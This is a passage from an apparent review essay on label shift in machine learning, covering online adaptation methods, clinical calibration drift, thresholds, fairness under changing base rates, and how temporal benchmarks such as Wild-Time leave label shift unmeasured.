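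Bai and colleagues therefore use dynamic regret, which compares the method in every round with the best model for that round. Their method, ATLAS, updates the model's own parameters. It estimates the current loss by weighting the loss on each class in the old labelled data by that class's estimated new proportion. The best update size depends on how quickly the proportions are changing, which nobody knows in advance. ATLAS therefore trains several models with different update sizes and averages their parameters, giving more weight to models with lower estimated losses so far. It needs only nine models for 10,000 rounds.

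The bound on the method's total dynamic regret is proportional to V^(1/3) T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds and V is the sum of the changes in class proportions from round to round. Dividing by T gives a bound on average regret that is proportional to the cube root of the average change per round, V/T. This average bound halves if the proportions change an eighth as fast, but it doesn't shrink however long the method runs if they keep jumping by large amounts. No other method can guarantee a substantially better rate in the worst case.

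On synthetic data with sudden random changes in class proportions, ATLAS reduced the error rate from 7.79% to 4.04%, while Follow The History reduced it only to 6.60%. When the proportions changed slowly and steadily, Follow The History had a lower error rate than ATLAS (4.70% against 5.44%), despite ATLAS's worst-case guarantee.

Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Online Label Shift*, returned to adjusting the classifier's probabilities instead of its parameters. Their method tracks the class proportions separately, averaging the noisy estimates over longer periods when the proportions seem stable and over shorter ones when they seem to be changing. It has the same kind of dynamic-regret guarantee without assuming convexity, and it works with classifiers that gradient descent can't update, such as decision trees.

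In one test, Baby and colleagues used real arXiv papers but imposed sudden random changes in the class proportions. Their method reduced the error rate from 23% to 19%, compared with 20% for Follow The History. With the true proportions, the same classifier would have had an error rate of 7.7%, so the main difficulty was therefore estimating fast-changing proportions from ten unlabelled papers per round. They report similar findings on SHL, a dataset on how people move around, in which the proportions changed naturally over time.

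All of these guarantees assume that p(x|y) stays fixed while the method runs, which becomes less plausible over longer periods. *Online Feature Updates Improve Online (Generalized) Label Shift Adaptation* (2024) relaxes this assumption by also updating the features that the classifier extracts from its inputs. It covers generalized label shift, in which only the distribution of those features within each class must stay fixed.

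### When the inputs within each class change too

Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *RLSbench*, tested what happens when the class proportions and p(x|y) both change. They drew 56 pairs of an original and a new population from 14 datasets of images, text and tables. For example, a classifier might learn from photographs and then label sketches, or learn from one set of hospitals and then work in another. The class proportions hardly differed within these pairs, so they resampled the new data to create shifts in those proportions ranging from none to severe. This produced 560 pairs, on which they trained more than 30,000 models.

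The benchmark covers 13 methods of domain adaptation, which use labelled data from the original population and unlabelled data from the new one. They take several approaches:

- Domain alignment trains a network so that its features have similar distributions in the two populations.
- Self-training treats the classifier's own predictions on the new data as labels and trains on them.
- Test-time adaptation adjusts a few internal settings of a trained model to the new data.

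A change in class proportions can mislead all of these methods. Domain alignment is the clearest example. If half of the old images and 90% of the new ones show cats, and the rest show dogs, alignment can match the two sets of features overall only by giving some of the new cats the same features as the old dogs.

When the class proportions changed little or not at all, the adaptation methods often did better than a classifier trained only on the original data. Under the most severe changes, all the popular methods did worse than that classifier on average, except for a form of self-training called Noisy Student.

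Garg and colleagues then added two simple corrections. During training, they resampled the old data so that every class was equally common, and did the same with the new data, using the classifier's predictions in place of the missing labels. After training, they estimated the new class proportions with methods such as BBSE's successors and maximum likelihood, and adjusted the classifier's probabilities to match. These corrections often improved accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points when the class proportions changed a lot, and usually changed it by less than half a point when the proportions stayed the same.

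This is good evidence that the corrections can help even when strict label shift fails, although the theory behind the estimates then no longer applies. Ordinary adaptation methods with these corrections also beat several methods designed for combined shifts, including one by Tachet des Combes and colleagues. But no method was best everywhere. On text, the best method overall was the classifier trained only on the original data, with its probabilities adjusted for the estimated class proportions. On images, when the class proportions had barely changed, this adjustment slightly reduced the accuracy of Noisy Student and some test-time methods.

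The corrected classifiers still performed worse than they could have with the true proportions. Garg and colleagues also found that the accuracy of the estimates depended on how p(x|y) had changed, and they had no theory to predict when the estimates would fail. Using labels from the new population instead of the old one to decide when to stop training changed accuracy by about 2 points on images and 8 points on tabular data, but a developer without new labels can't do this.

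## Changing demographics and other cases where label shift matters

Many classifiers sort people, and populations change as people age, migrate, and join or leave a service. Demographic change can reach a classifier in three ways:

- The demographic group is itself the label. A program that tells male from female students in school portraits meets new class proportions when a boys' school starts admitting girls.
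- The group affects how common the label is. Heart disease becomes more common in a town as its residents get older, even if the risk at each age stays the same.
- The mix of groups within a class changes. The town's heart patients are now older on average, and so are its residents without heart disease.

The new mix of boys and girls among the students is label shift if boys and girls each look the same as before. An aging town population produces label shift only if the classifier's inputs are similar for old and young people with the same diagnosis. Otherwise, the changing mix of ages within each diagnosis changes the inputs for that diagnosis, which is class-conditional shift.

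The terms vary here too. In *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022) use "demographic shift" for a change in the proportions of the groups. They use "label shift" for a change in p(y) that leaves the distribution of inputs fixed for each combination of label and group. They add that most real shifts combine more than one type.

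Demographic change can explain less of a shift in class proportions than it seems to. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) examines 1.74 million operations at hospitals of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Between 2013 and 2023, the share of operations on women rose from 7.6% to 11.5%, and the share of patients readmitted within 30 days fell from 9.3% to 7.3%. Women had lower readmission rates than men, so the growing share of women should have lowered the overall rate. But even if no woman had ever been readmitted, the change in the mix of patients alone would have lowered the rate only to 8.9%. Most of the fall must have come from lower readmission rates among men, among women, or both.

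### An ageing population in numbers

Suppose a disease affects 5% of people under 65 and 20% of people aged 65 or over. A test has a recall and a specificity of 0.9 in younger people. In older people, who more often have other illnesses that confuse it, both are 0.8. None of these figures changes, but the older group grows from 20% to 40% of the population. For 1,000 people, the results are:

| | Before | After |
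|---|---|---|
| People under 65 / 65 or over | 800 / 200 | 600 / 400 |
| Sick people under 65 / 65 or over | 40 / 40 | 30 / 80 |
| Prevalence | 8% | 11% |
| Share of the sick who are 65 or over | 50% | 73% |
| Share of the healthy who are 65 or over | 17% | 36% |
| Recall | 0.850 | 0.827 |
| Specificity | 0.883 | 0.864 |
| Accuracy | 0.880 | 0.860 |

Prevalence rises because older people are more often sick. Recall and specificity fall because both classes now contain more older people, for whom the test works less well. If recall and specificity had not changed, the higher prevalence would have lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. The other 1.9 points of the drop come from the new mix of ages within each class.

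Correcting for label shift doesn't help much. Before the change, 39% of people with a positive result were sick, and afterwards 43% were. Applying the standard label-shift correction with the new prevalence would give 47%, which is as far from the truth as the old 39%.

A doctor who takes the patient's age into account needs no correction. After a positive result, a younger patient has a 32% chance of disease and an older one has a 50% chance, both before and after the population aged. Once age is among the inputs, the change is covariate shift, as in the crop example, and the label-shift correction would wrongly raise the older patient's probability from 50% to 59%.

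Real patients show a similar pattern. Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, tested a publicly released model called EchoNext-Mini on 45,878 patients from a hospital that had not supplied its training data. The model estimates the risk of structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram, age and sex. The results by age were:

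| Age | Patients | Prevalence | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 19,492 | 31.7% | 0.773 |
| 65 to 79 | 15,360 | 50.9% | 0.751 |
| 80 or over | 11,026 | 69.5% | 0.732 |

If the youngest group's share of patients fell by ten percentage points and the oldest group's rose by the same amount, overall prevalence would rise from 47% to 51% without any change in the risk at a given age. More of the patients would also come from the group that the model ranks least well. Higher prevalence can't explain the lower AUC among older patients, and Otabor and colleagues think a different mix of cases is the more likely reason. All of these patients later had a heart scan, so the disease was much more common among them than in the general population.

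### Risk estimates that go out of date

A model's accuracy can stay stable while its predicted probabilities become wrong. Hospitals often use those probabilities directly, for example to advise a patient on the risk of an operation.

*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2017) tracks the risks predicted by seven models over nine years. Davis and colleagues trained the models on 2003 admissions to VA hospitals to predict which patients would develop acute kidney injury during their stay, then tested them on each later year's admissions. The models continued to rank patients about as well as before, with AUCs of roughly 0.75, but all of them increasingly overestimated the risk. The rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the same period, and Davis and colleagues found that changes in this rate were strongly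 linked to the growing overestimates. Davis's thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (2017), reports that models of death within 30 days of admission also lost calibration but still ranked patients about as well.

If the fall in kidney injury had been pure label shift, a patient with an estimated risk of 20% would have had an actual risk of about 16.5%. But judging from the records, p(x|y) changed too. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, note that the patients became older and that more of them had a history of diabetes or cancer. If such patients are at higher risk of kidney injury, label shift alone would have made them slightly rarer as kidney injury declined. The overestimates also grew over time in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and the neural network, a difference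 that Davis and colleagues connect to changes in how the inputs related to the outcome. The study is therefore good evidence that risk estimates go wrong when a condition becomes rarer, but it doesn't isolate the effect of label shift.

Van Calster and colleagues describe an even larger error in EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, the death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% (1.4 times the death rate) to 7.6% (2.7 times). The AUC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so someone who monitored only how well the model ranked patients by risk would have seen no problem.

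Label shift can't explain the rise in predicted risk. The model generally gives higher risks to patients who die than to those who survive, so if only the death rate had fallen, the average prediction would have fallen too. Instead, surgeons were operating on older patients with more risk factors, and fewer of them were dying. The researchers who analysed the operations suggested that better anaesthesia and care may have made surgeons more willing to operate on them.

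Other errors come from how people assemble the data. *RCAF for patient-level thyroid ultrasound malignancy prediction under leakage-free evaluation and calibration* developed a model on a group of patients in which 26% had malignant nodules and tested it on another in which 48% did. If only the proportions differed, a patient with an estimated risk of 30% in the first group would have a risk of 53% in the second. Correcting for the new proportions reduced the calibration error overall and for malignant nodules.

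EchoNext-Mini's estimates for individual heart conditions were much further off. Its average estimated risk of aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, was 40%, although only 5% of patients had it. For fluid around the heart, the figures were 39% and 0.6%. The model made similar overestimates on the test data released with the model, so the new hospital did not cause them. Otabor and colleagues corrected most of the error by adding the log-odds of each condition's frequency in the training data to the model's output, which is the usual correction for a model trained on balanced data. The correction required no labels from the new hospital and left the ranking of patients unchanged.

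### Thresholds set for the old proportions

Wrong probabilities lead to wrong decisions when a hospital acts on a fixed threshold. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of recommending a biopsy to every man whose risk of high-grade prostate cancer is at least 10%. Suppose label shift then halves the odds of the disease. The model now gives an estimate of 18% to a man whose true risk is 10%, so men with estimates between 10% and 18% are recommended a biopsy even though their true risk is below the threshold.

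*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* found that thresholds tuned at one prevalence did not transfer well to another in the 30 medical image tasks mentioned earlier. The study assumes that p(x|y) stays fixed, so it shows the effects label shift can have but not how often it happens in hospitals. A follow-up by Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), found that developers can estimate the new prevalence accurately without labelling any new images.

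A formal guarantee on the overall error rate can fail when the share of each class changes. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) tested eleven language models on clinical decisions to accept or reject. The researchers set thresholds meant to keep errors, measured as disagreements, below 5% of the decisions the system certified. They then kept the thresholds fixed and varied the share of "reject" cases from 5% to 50%. When the thresholds controlled only the overall error rate, the worst model's rate was between 5.7% and 9.5%, depending on the share of "reject" cases. When they controlled errors in each class separately, no model's error rate exceeded 3.9%. The guarantee for each class still requires the cases within that class to resemble earlier ones.

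An overall guarantee is most dangerous when the rare class matters most. Some triage systems use conformal prediction, which gives each patient a set of possible labels and guarantees that the set will contain the true label for a chosen share of patients, such as 90%. If 50 of 1,000 patients are in danger, a system could meet that guarantee with sets that contain the true label for 900 of the 950 safe patients and none of the 50 in danger. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) studied lung cancer patients and found that a system could release patients unsafely even after a correction for the new prevalence, because a single threshold for everyone depends mostly on the scores of the common class.

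Thresholds can also fail for reasons other than a change in class proportions. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers used historical data to set an AI system's thresholds at two screening services. In the first two weeks, the system recommended calling back 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers called back 3.8% and 5.3%. Resetting the thresholds with the new data reduced the system's rates to 6.7% and 10%. Its AUC was 0.98 in both the historical and the new data. Few women in a screening programme have cancer, so a change in the cancer rate could explain very little of the excess. Either the scores of women without cancer had changed, or the historical data did not represent those women well.

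### False alarms when a condition is rare

The RARE25 challenge shows how useless alarms can become when a disease is as rare in the test data as it is in practice. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes how eleven teams built systems to find early cancerous changes in images of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition in which the lining of the gullet has altered. Doctors examine these patients regularly, but few of the images show such changes.

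The test set had 23,176 normal images and 3,232 with cancerous changes, a ratio of about 7 to 1. Jaspers and colleagues set each system's threshold to catch 90% of the changes. The best system had an AUC of 0.920 and a precision of 32%. When they resampled the images to a ratio of 100 to 1, which they consider realistic for routine examinations, that system's precision fell to 3.5%, or about 28 false alarms for every real finding.

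Label shift accounts for almost all of this fall, as expected when researchers only resample the images. A precision of 32% on the full test set implies that the system flagged about 27% of the normal images. With 100 normal images for each positive one, the same rates give a precision of 3.3%, very close to the reported figure.

One team's model was 97% accurate on held-out images but missed about a third of those with cancerous changes, so the problem would not have been clear from accuracy alone. Lowering the model's threshold to catch 90% of the images with cancerous changes would have reduced its precision from 78% to 9%, even though about one image in twenty was positive.

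Hospitals may stop using a system that raises too many alarms. In their surgical study, Davis and colleagues cite a sepsis model whose alerts rose by 43% in the first months of the coronavirus pandemic, after which the hospital temporarily turned it off. Both the patients and their symptoms had changed, so this was not label shift alone.

The opposite error matters to public health agencies. In Lecestre's example, a classifier trained when a disease was rare underestimates the share of people who are sick during an epidemic. Counts of demographic groups are biased in the same way when they come from a classifier's labels. If a program correctly identified the sex of 90% of male and 90% of female surgical patients, its raw counts would show the share of women rising by 3.1 percentage points instead of the true 3.9.

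### Fairness when base rates change

A base rate is the share of a group that has a given outcome. When base rates change, a classifier can treat two groups equally by one measure and unequally by another.

Suppose a test has a recall of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 in two groups, and 10% of each group has the disease. The prevalence then doubles to 20% in group B, while the inputs for sick and healthy people in each group stay the same. The results are:

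| | Group A | Group B, before | Group B, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Recall / specificity | 0.8 / 0.9 | 0.8 / 0.9 | 0.8 / 0.9 |
| Share of people with a positive result | 17% | 17% | 24% |
| Positive results that are correct | 47% | 47% | 67% |
| Negative results that are correct | 98% | 98% | 95% |

The test now meets only one of three common definitions of fairness. It still meets equalized odds, which requires recall and specificity to be equal across groups. It no longer meets equality of predictive values, which requires a positive or a negative result to be equally reliable in each group. It also does not meet demographic parity, which requires each group to have the same share of positive results.

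If a test has the same recall and specificity in two groups with different base rates of disease, a positive result is less reliable in the group with the lower base rate, unless the test has no false positives. This is because the odds that a positive result is correct equal the odds of disease in the group multiplied by recall / (1 − specificity). A developer could use separate thresholds to bring the predictive values closer together, but recall and specificity would then differ between the groups, so someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more for the intended use.

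Keeping a single threshold is also a choice, and it can be expected to produce different recall and specificity in groups with different outcome rates. In the surgical study, Davis and colleagues trained a model on 2013 data to predict readmission and flagged every patient with a predicted risk above 8.8%. Among patients from the same year, recall was 14 percentage points lower for women than for men and specificity was 11 points higher, although AUC did not clearly differ. Accuracy was 10 points higher for women, so by that measure the model seemed to work better for them, even though it missed a larger share of their readmissions.

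Davis and colleagues then tracked models for readmission, death and pneumonia every quarter until 2023, by race and sex. They tested the original models and versions recalibrated whenever calibration worsened in the whole population. Some gaps between groups changed over the years, and when they did, updating the model sometimes restored fairness and sometimes widened the gap. This is plausible because an adjustment that suits the average patient can overcorrect for one group and undercorrect for another. The study doesn't separate changes in base rates from changes in the inputs, and its estimates for women were imprecise because the data included few women.

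Predictions can also change base rates, because people act on them. Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, compare fairness measures before and after a classifier goes into use. They make two main assumptions:

- The population stays the same, both in its characteristics and in how each person would respond to each possible decision. Only the decisions change.
- Each person's outcome depends only on the decision about that person, and not on decisions about others.

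In one simulation, a program predicts who will become a homeowner. People with low incomes have a 30% chance of becoming one without a loan, and a loan multiplies their odds by ten, which raises the chance to 81%. At first, lenders approve 30% of low-income applicants in each of two groups. The program predicts that low-income applicants won't become homeowners, and it is right about 55% of them. If lenders respond by approving 80% of low-income applicants in the disadvantaged group, the prediction is right for only 29% of them but still for 55% in the other group. The program's predictive values were equal across the two groups in training but become unequal in use, because lenders helped people it had predicted wouldn't become homeowners.

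Here the distribution of inputs stays the same while p(y|x) changes, so this is what Mishler and Dalmasso call concept shift, not label shift. Recall and specificity can therefore change too. In a second simulation, a program that predicts who will become a homeowner starts with equal error rates in both groups. Lenders then approve more loans for people in one group whom the program predicts will become homeowners. Its false positive and false negative rates both fall in that group, so the error rates are no longer equal. A hospital or bank that sees predictive values diverge should therefore check recall and specificity within each group. If these have changed by more than chance would explain, changing base rates are not the only cause.

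Mishler and Dalmasso recommend judging fairness by what would have happened without the intervention, such as whether an applicant would have become a homeowner without a loan. Under their assumptions, this measure doesn't change when lenders change their decisions. But researchers can't observe this outcome for people who received a loan, so they have to estimate it.

### Whether these are failures of prediction

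For some uses, the model still predicts well in most of these cases, and only its threshold or calibration has failed.

Label shift can make a model's probabilities wrong, but it leaves the order of people's scores unchanged, so it doesn't affect who is chosen when the highest scorers fill a fixed number of places. Otabor and colleagues calculated that if a hospital could scan only 10% of the patients they studied, choosing those with the highest scores would find 19% of the heart disease, against 10% if it chose at random. The real gain would be smaller, because doctors don't choose patients at random.

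The reply also works for yes-or-no decisions if the ranking is good and someone knows the new class proportions, since moving the threshold is then easy. Sometimes the threshold doesn't even need to move. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) compared two text classifiers after choosing thresholds at which they would answer 80% of cases. Moderate changes in class proportions had little effect on how those thresholds performed, but the two classifiers differed greatly in error. A developer in that position would gain more from choosing the better model than from correcting for the shift.

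But the ranking itself can become wrong when base rates change in only one group. Suppose a younger patient has a 30% risk and an older patient has a 35% risk. If the odds of the disease double among younger people only, the younger patient's risk rises to 46%, and a clinic should now see that patient first. The original ranking is still right within each age group but no longer right across the whole waiting list.

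For rare conditions, a better threshold may not exist. Jaspers and colleagues had already chosen the threshold that caught 90% of cancerous changes, and calibrating the best system's probabilities would only have shown that 3.5% of its alarms were real. To keep a precision of 32% at 100 to 1, the system would have to flag about 2% of normal images instead of 27%. That requires a classifier that separates the classes much better, even though label shift did not make this one any worse at telling images apart.

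Changing the threshold cannot fix a poor ranking. *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification* tested heart-sound classifiers on two new datasets, one with 20.5% abnormal recordings and the other with 80%. Resetting the threshold changed very little on one of the datasets. On the one with 80% abnormal recordings, one classifier had an average precision of 0.783, below the 0.800 that random scores would get.

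The reply is weakest when people use the probability itself. A patient deciding whether to have heart surgery needs to know how likely they are to die, not how their risk ranks among other patients. By 2011, EuroSCORE was overstating the risk of death almost threefold on average.

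## How temporal benchmarks leave label shift unmeasured

It was easy to see that deaths after heart surgery had become rarer, because the researchers who tested EuroSCORE gave the death rate alongside the model's predictions. The designers of general temporal benchmarks often publish scores without the matching class proportions. Label shift can then go unmeasured in two ways:

- The designers remove the change in class proportions, or choose a measure that doesn't respond to it. If the score still drops, something other than label shift must be responsible.
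- The designers leave the change in the data but report a single score, such as accuracy. A drop may then come from the class proportions, the inputs within each class, or both.

Both can happen within one benchmark, and Wild-Time is an example.

### The six tasks in Wild-Time

Yao and colleagues built Wild-Time from five datasets, one of which supplies two tasks. With ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all past examples, the scores were:

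| Task | Labels | Measure | In-period score | Later score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook: tell male from female students in portraits | 2 | Accuracy | 97.99% | 79.50% | 18.49 |
| FMoW-Time: name the land use in a satellite image | 62 | Accuracy | 58.07% | 54.07% | 4.00 |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 2 | Accuracy | 73.00% | 61.33% | 11.67 |
| Death in hospital | 2 | AUC | 90.89% | 72.89% | 18.00 |
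| HuffPost: find a news article's category from its headline | 11 | Accuracy | 79.40% | 70.42% | 8.98 |
| arXiv: find a paper's main category from its title | 172 | Accuracy | 53.78% | 45.94% | 7.84 |

Label shift can't explain the two largest drops. In Yearbook the two classes are about equally common, so an in-period accuracy of 97.99% means neither class had recall much below 96%. Label shift can't push accuracy below the lower of the two recalls, so it could not have brought the score down to 79.50%. For predicting deaths in hospital, Yao and colleagues used AUC because deaths are rare, and strict label shift doesn't affect AUC. Chance may have contributed to this second drop, since the later score had a standard deviation of 9 points over three training runs.

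The other four drops are harder to interpret. In a two-class task, label shift can't change accuracy by more than the class proportions change. The share of patients readmitted would therefore have to change by at least 12 percentage points for label shift to explain the whole drop in the readmission task. That seems like a lot for one hospital, but a smaller change could explain part of the drop.

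With many labels, the class proportions could matter much more. Suppose recall ranged from 20% to 80% across the arXiv categories. If 13% of all papers moved from the best-recognised categories to the worst-recognised ones, accuracy would fall by 7.8 points even if each category's papers looked the same as before. The proportions could also have shifted towards the better-recognised categories and hidden a larger fall in recall.

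Yao and colleagues plotted the class proportions for every dataset in Wild-Time, wrote that they change in all of them, and described this as a shift that the benchmark is meant to address. But the charts are hard to use. Only the two-class charts have a legend, so a reader can't tell which line belongs to which arXiv or HuffPost category. The vertical axis for readmissions goes up to 1.5 billion examples, although the dataset has about 270,000 records. The tables give the number of examples in each period but not in each class, and the results don't include recall for each class. Yao and colleagues also did not sort the changes into types, which they list as a limitation.

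They checked whether the later examples were simply harder by training new classifiers on data from all periods and testing them on later periods. Accuracy rose from 45.94% to 52.12% on arXiv and from 70.42% to 78.11% on HuffPost. Much of the drop therefore came from what the older classifiers had not learned. But the new classifiers had learned the later vocabulary and the later class proportions together. On the readmission task, accuracy fell from 61.33% to 57.18%, so the check failed.

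Another result from Yao and colleagues has the same ambiguity. When they trained the arXiv classifier on one year after another, accuracy fell only from 51.42% to 50.31%. They explain that this kind of training biases a classifier towards the most recent years. That bias would help whether the vocabulary had changed or some categories had grown.

### Keeping only the labels that appear in every period

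The original HuffPost dataset has about 200,000 headlines in 41 categories. Yao and colleagues kept the 11 categories that appear in every year from 2012 to 2018, which left about 64,000 headlines.

This is reasonable because a classifier cannot recognise a category that was missing from its training data. A website may also rename a section, which replaces one label with another while the articles stay the same.

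But the filter removes the most extreme changes in class proportions, and it can hide smaller ones too. Suppose sport and technology each make up 10% of a site's headlines, then fall to 5% each as a new section grows. If the benchmark's designers keep only sport and technology, each class makes up half of the remaining headlines both before and after, so the data no longer shows the change.

Yao and colleagues did not apply this filter to arXiv. They trained their classifier on papers dated up to 2016, and arXiv opened new subject areas for economics and electrical engineering in 2017. The classifier would have seen few or no examples of those categories, so it could misclassify every later paper in them. The drops on HuffPost and arXiv therefore don't measure quite the same thing.

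Holzinger and Colletti kept only seven of arXiv's 176 categories: machine learning, computer vision, artificial intelligence and four branches of physics. The first three almost certainly grew much faster than the physics categories between 2000 and 2025, so the class proportions in this selection may well have changed a lot. Holzinger and Colletti say the category mix changed but don't give the number of papers in each category by year.

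### Making the classes equally common

The simplest way to remove label shift is to draw the same number of examples from every class in every period. Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2024) did this with small colour photographs in *Seq-to-Final*. They built artificial histories by changing the images or labels step by step, and asked how a developer could best use the older data to classify images from the final step.

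Ji and colleagues change the data in six ways. They add noise, rotate the images, tint them red, swap the labels, rotate the images in a direction that depends on the label, or replace some of the subtypes within a class. None of these alters the class proportions. They point out that swapping labels, so that planes become "trucks" and trucks become "planes", isn't label shift because every class stays equally common.

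In one history, where the last change was a label swap, a classifier trained on all the steps together got only 19% of the final images right. The class proportions stayed the same throughout, so they can't explain the low accuracy.

Replacing subtypes comes closest to label shift. The vehicle class starts with bicycles and motorcycles, then gains pick-up trucks, buses and trains as the original types drop out. If each type of vehicle had its own label, the class proportions would change, as in the example of influenza and colds.

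Ji and colleagues found that methods designed to use the order of the steps did no better than pooling all the older data and then fine-tuning on the final step. They did not test whether this holds for label shift, where the order could be useful because a class that has grown from 10% to 20% to 30% may well keep growing. However, developers in this benchmark get 4,000 labelled examples from the final step. If a class makes up 10% of the data, they can estimate its share with a standard error of about half a percentage point, so they would have little need to extrapolate.

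Holzinger and Colletti describe the labels in Yearbook as approximately balanced over time, so the classes did not have to be rebalanced, and they give this natural balance as their reason for using accuracy.

### Weighting the training examples

Designers can also keep the class proportions and change how much each example counts in training. Holzinger and Colletti did this with Amazon reviews, where the task is to predict a rating of one to five stars from the text. They weighted each rating by the total number of reviews divided by the number with that rating. If 60% of reviews had five stars and 5% had one star, an error on a one-star review would count 12 times as much as the same error on a five-star review.

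They use the weights because the many five-star reviews would otherwise dominate training, and the model would learn little from the rare low ratings. They also want to make sure a change in the share of positive reviews can't by itself explain a decline over time.

The earlier example with two bell curves shows how much weighting can matter. Suppose class A makes up 10% of the training data. Ordinary training puts the threshold at 1.10 and gives 93.0% accuracy. If A then grows to half of the data, accuracy falls to 72.1%, a drop of 21 points from label shift alone. If the developer instead weights the examples so that both classes count equally, the threshold is 0 and accuracy is 84.1% both before and after the shift.

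Weighted training can remove the drop, but in this case the classifier starts out 9 points less accurate. Results from a benchmark that uses weighted training also may not apply to a classifier trained without it, which can be much more sensitive to label shift.

### Choosing measures that ignore class proportions

For the Amazon reviews, Holzinger and Colletti calculate the mean squared error separately for each rating and then take the unweighted average. Like balanced accuracy, this balanced error stays fixed under label shift.

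A recurrent network (a model that reads text word by word) trained on reviews up to mid-2020 had a balanced error of 0.614 on held-out reviews from the first half of that year and 0.706 on later reviews. The balanced error also rose for all 18 other models trained on reviews up to the same date. Label shift can't cause this increase, so reviews with a given rating must have become harder for the models to score. But the balanced error doesn't show whether five-star reviews became more common, or how much the ordinary error changed.

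For the arXiv papers, Holzinger and Colletti calculate an AUC for each of the seven categories and average them. This macro AUC gives each category equal weight, but like other one-against-the-rest measures, each category's AUC can change with the mix of the other categories.

Suppose a classifier's AUC is 0.99 when it separates machine-learning papers from physics papers, but only 0.90 when it separates them from other papers on artificial intelligence. If 80% of the papers outside machine learning are physics and the rest are on artificial intelligence, the overall AUC for machine learning is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.972. If the physics share falls to 50%, the AUC falls to 0.945, even though the papers of each kind have not changed.

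That fall of 2.7 points is about as large as the declines of 2.7 to 3.4 points that Holzinger and Colletti report for the models they trained themselves. They suggest the declines were small because the language model that supplied the text features had already been trained on the vocabulary. That may be right, but part of the remaining decline could still come from the changing mix of categories. The effect of that change on the average AUC is hard to guess without the category counts, because the AUC for a physics category could rise as more of the other papers come from computer science.

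### Choosing datasets and dates because scores fall

Yao and colleagues included a dataset only if performance dropped substantially but gradually between the training and test periods. They then compared split dates that put between 40% and 80% of the data in the training period, and chose the date that gave the largest drop.

The choice of training cutoff can greatly affect the measured drop in accuracy. Holzinger and Colletti trained a convolutional network on Yearbook's school portraits up to 1944, and it scored 98.8% on held-out portraits from that year and 81.4% on later ones. The same kind of network trained up to 1978 scored 86.8% on portraits from that year and 88.8% on later ones. Iovine and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on individual years of Yearbook and found an average accuracy of 94.7% on the training year and 91.8% on later years. The drop of 18.49 points in Wild-Time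 is therefore far from typical of how accuracy changes on later portraits.

The rule also affects which cases of label shift enter the benchmark. A dataset in which easily recognised classes became more common would probably be excluded, because accuracy might not fall. Researchers can't use a collection chosen this way to learn how often label shift is harmless, or how often a classifier badly needs a new threshold even though its accuracy is stable.

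One of the rejected datasets, in which a classifier sorts weather records into nine classes of precipitation, might have been informative. Yao and colleagues trained on October to April and tested on May to August. Accuracy was 46.08%, against 47.56% for a classifier trained on data from all the months, and they rejected the dataset because this gap was too small. Rainfall is seasonal in many places, so the class proportions may well have changed between the two periods. If they did, the dataset would be a real example of class proportions changing with little loss of accuracy.

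The requirement for gradual change also excludes an important case, disease outbreaks. A disease can go from rare to common within weeks, and a benchmark limited to slow changes doesn't measure how well classifiers perform when that happens.

### The case for leaving label shift out

These choices often suit what the designers want to know. Holzinger and Colletti wanted to compare types of neural network, and they argue that a measure dominated by the class proportions "would conflate shifts in the data with changes in the model". If five-star reviews became more common, a model that does well on them could get a lower average error without improving.

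Focusing on changes in the inputs within each class is also reasonable, since these are often harder to repair than label shift. Removing label shift makes it easier to see which methods cope with those changes.

The class proportions in a dataset may also reflect the collection method. Yao and colleagues sorted the arXiv papers by the date of their last update instead of their first submission. Their dataset has 69,400 papers for 2008, 229,161 for 2009 and 56,295 for 2010. A bulk update of old records is a more plausible explanation for the 2009 spike than scientists writing over three times as many papers for a single year. If those records came mostly from a few fields, the class proportions for 2009 would be poor evidence of what scientists were working on that year. A collection method can also hide a real change in class proportions.

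Designers who take this view have good reason to keep label shift out of their main score, but less reason to omit the class counts, which would help readers spot such artefacts.

### What the omission costs

A developer who sees the 8-point drop on arXiv can't tell whether to adjust the classifier's probabilities or pay people to label new examples.

The omission also affects which methods researchers test. Yao and colleagues compared 13 training methods on Wild-Time and concluded that none was consistently more robust than ordinary training. None of the 13 estimates the new class proportions and adjusts the classifier for them, so the conclusion doesn't cover the easiest fix for label shift. Wu and colleagues used such an adjustment on another set of arXiv papers and reduced the error rate by up to 1.7 percentage points without any new labels. The published results don't show whether it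 would have helped on Wild-Time.

Label shift may even have harmed some of the methods they did test. One method, CORAL, trains a network so that its features have similar averages and spreads in different periods. Garg and colleagues found that methods of this kind can do badly when the class proportions change. On arXiv, CORAL's accuracy fell by 11 points, from 53.25% to 42.32%, compared with 8 points for ordinary training. A change in class proportions could explain the larger drop, but so could new vocabulary. On the satellite images, CORAL's accuracy fell slightly less than it did with ordinary training.

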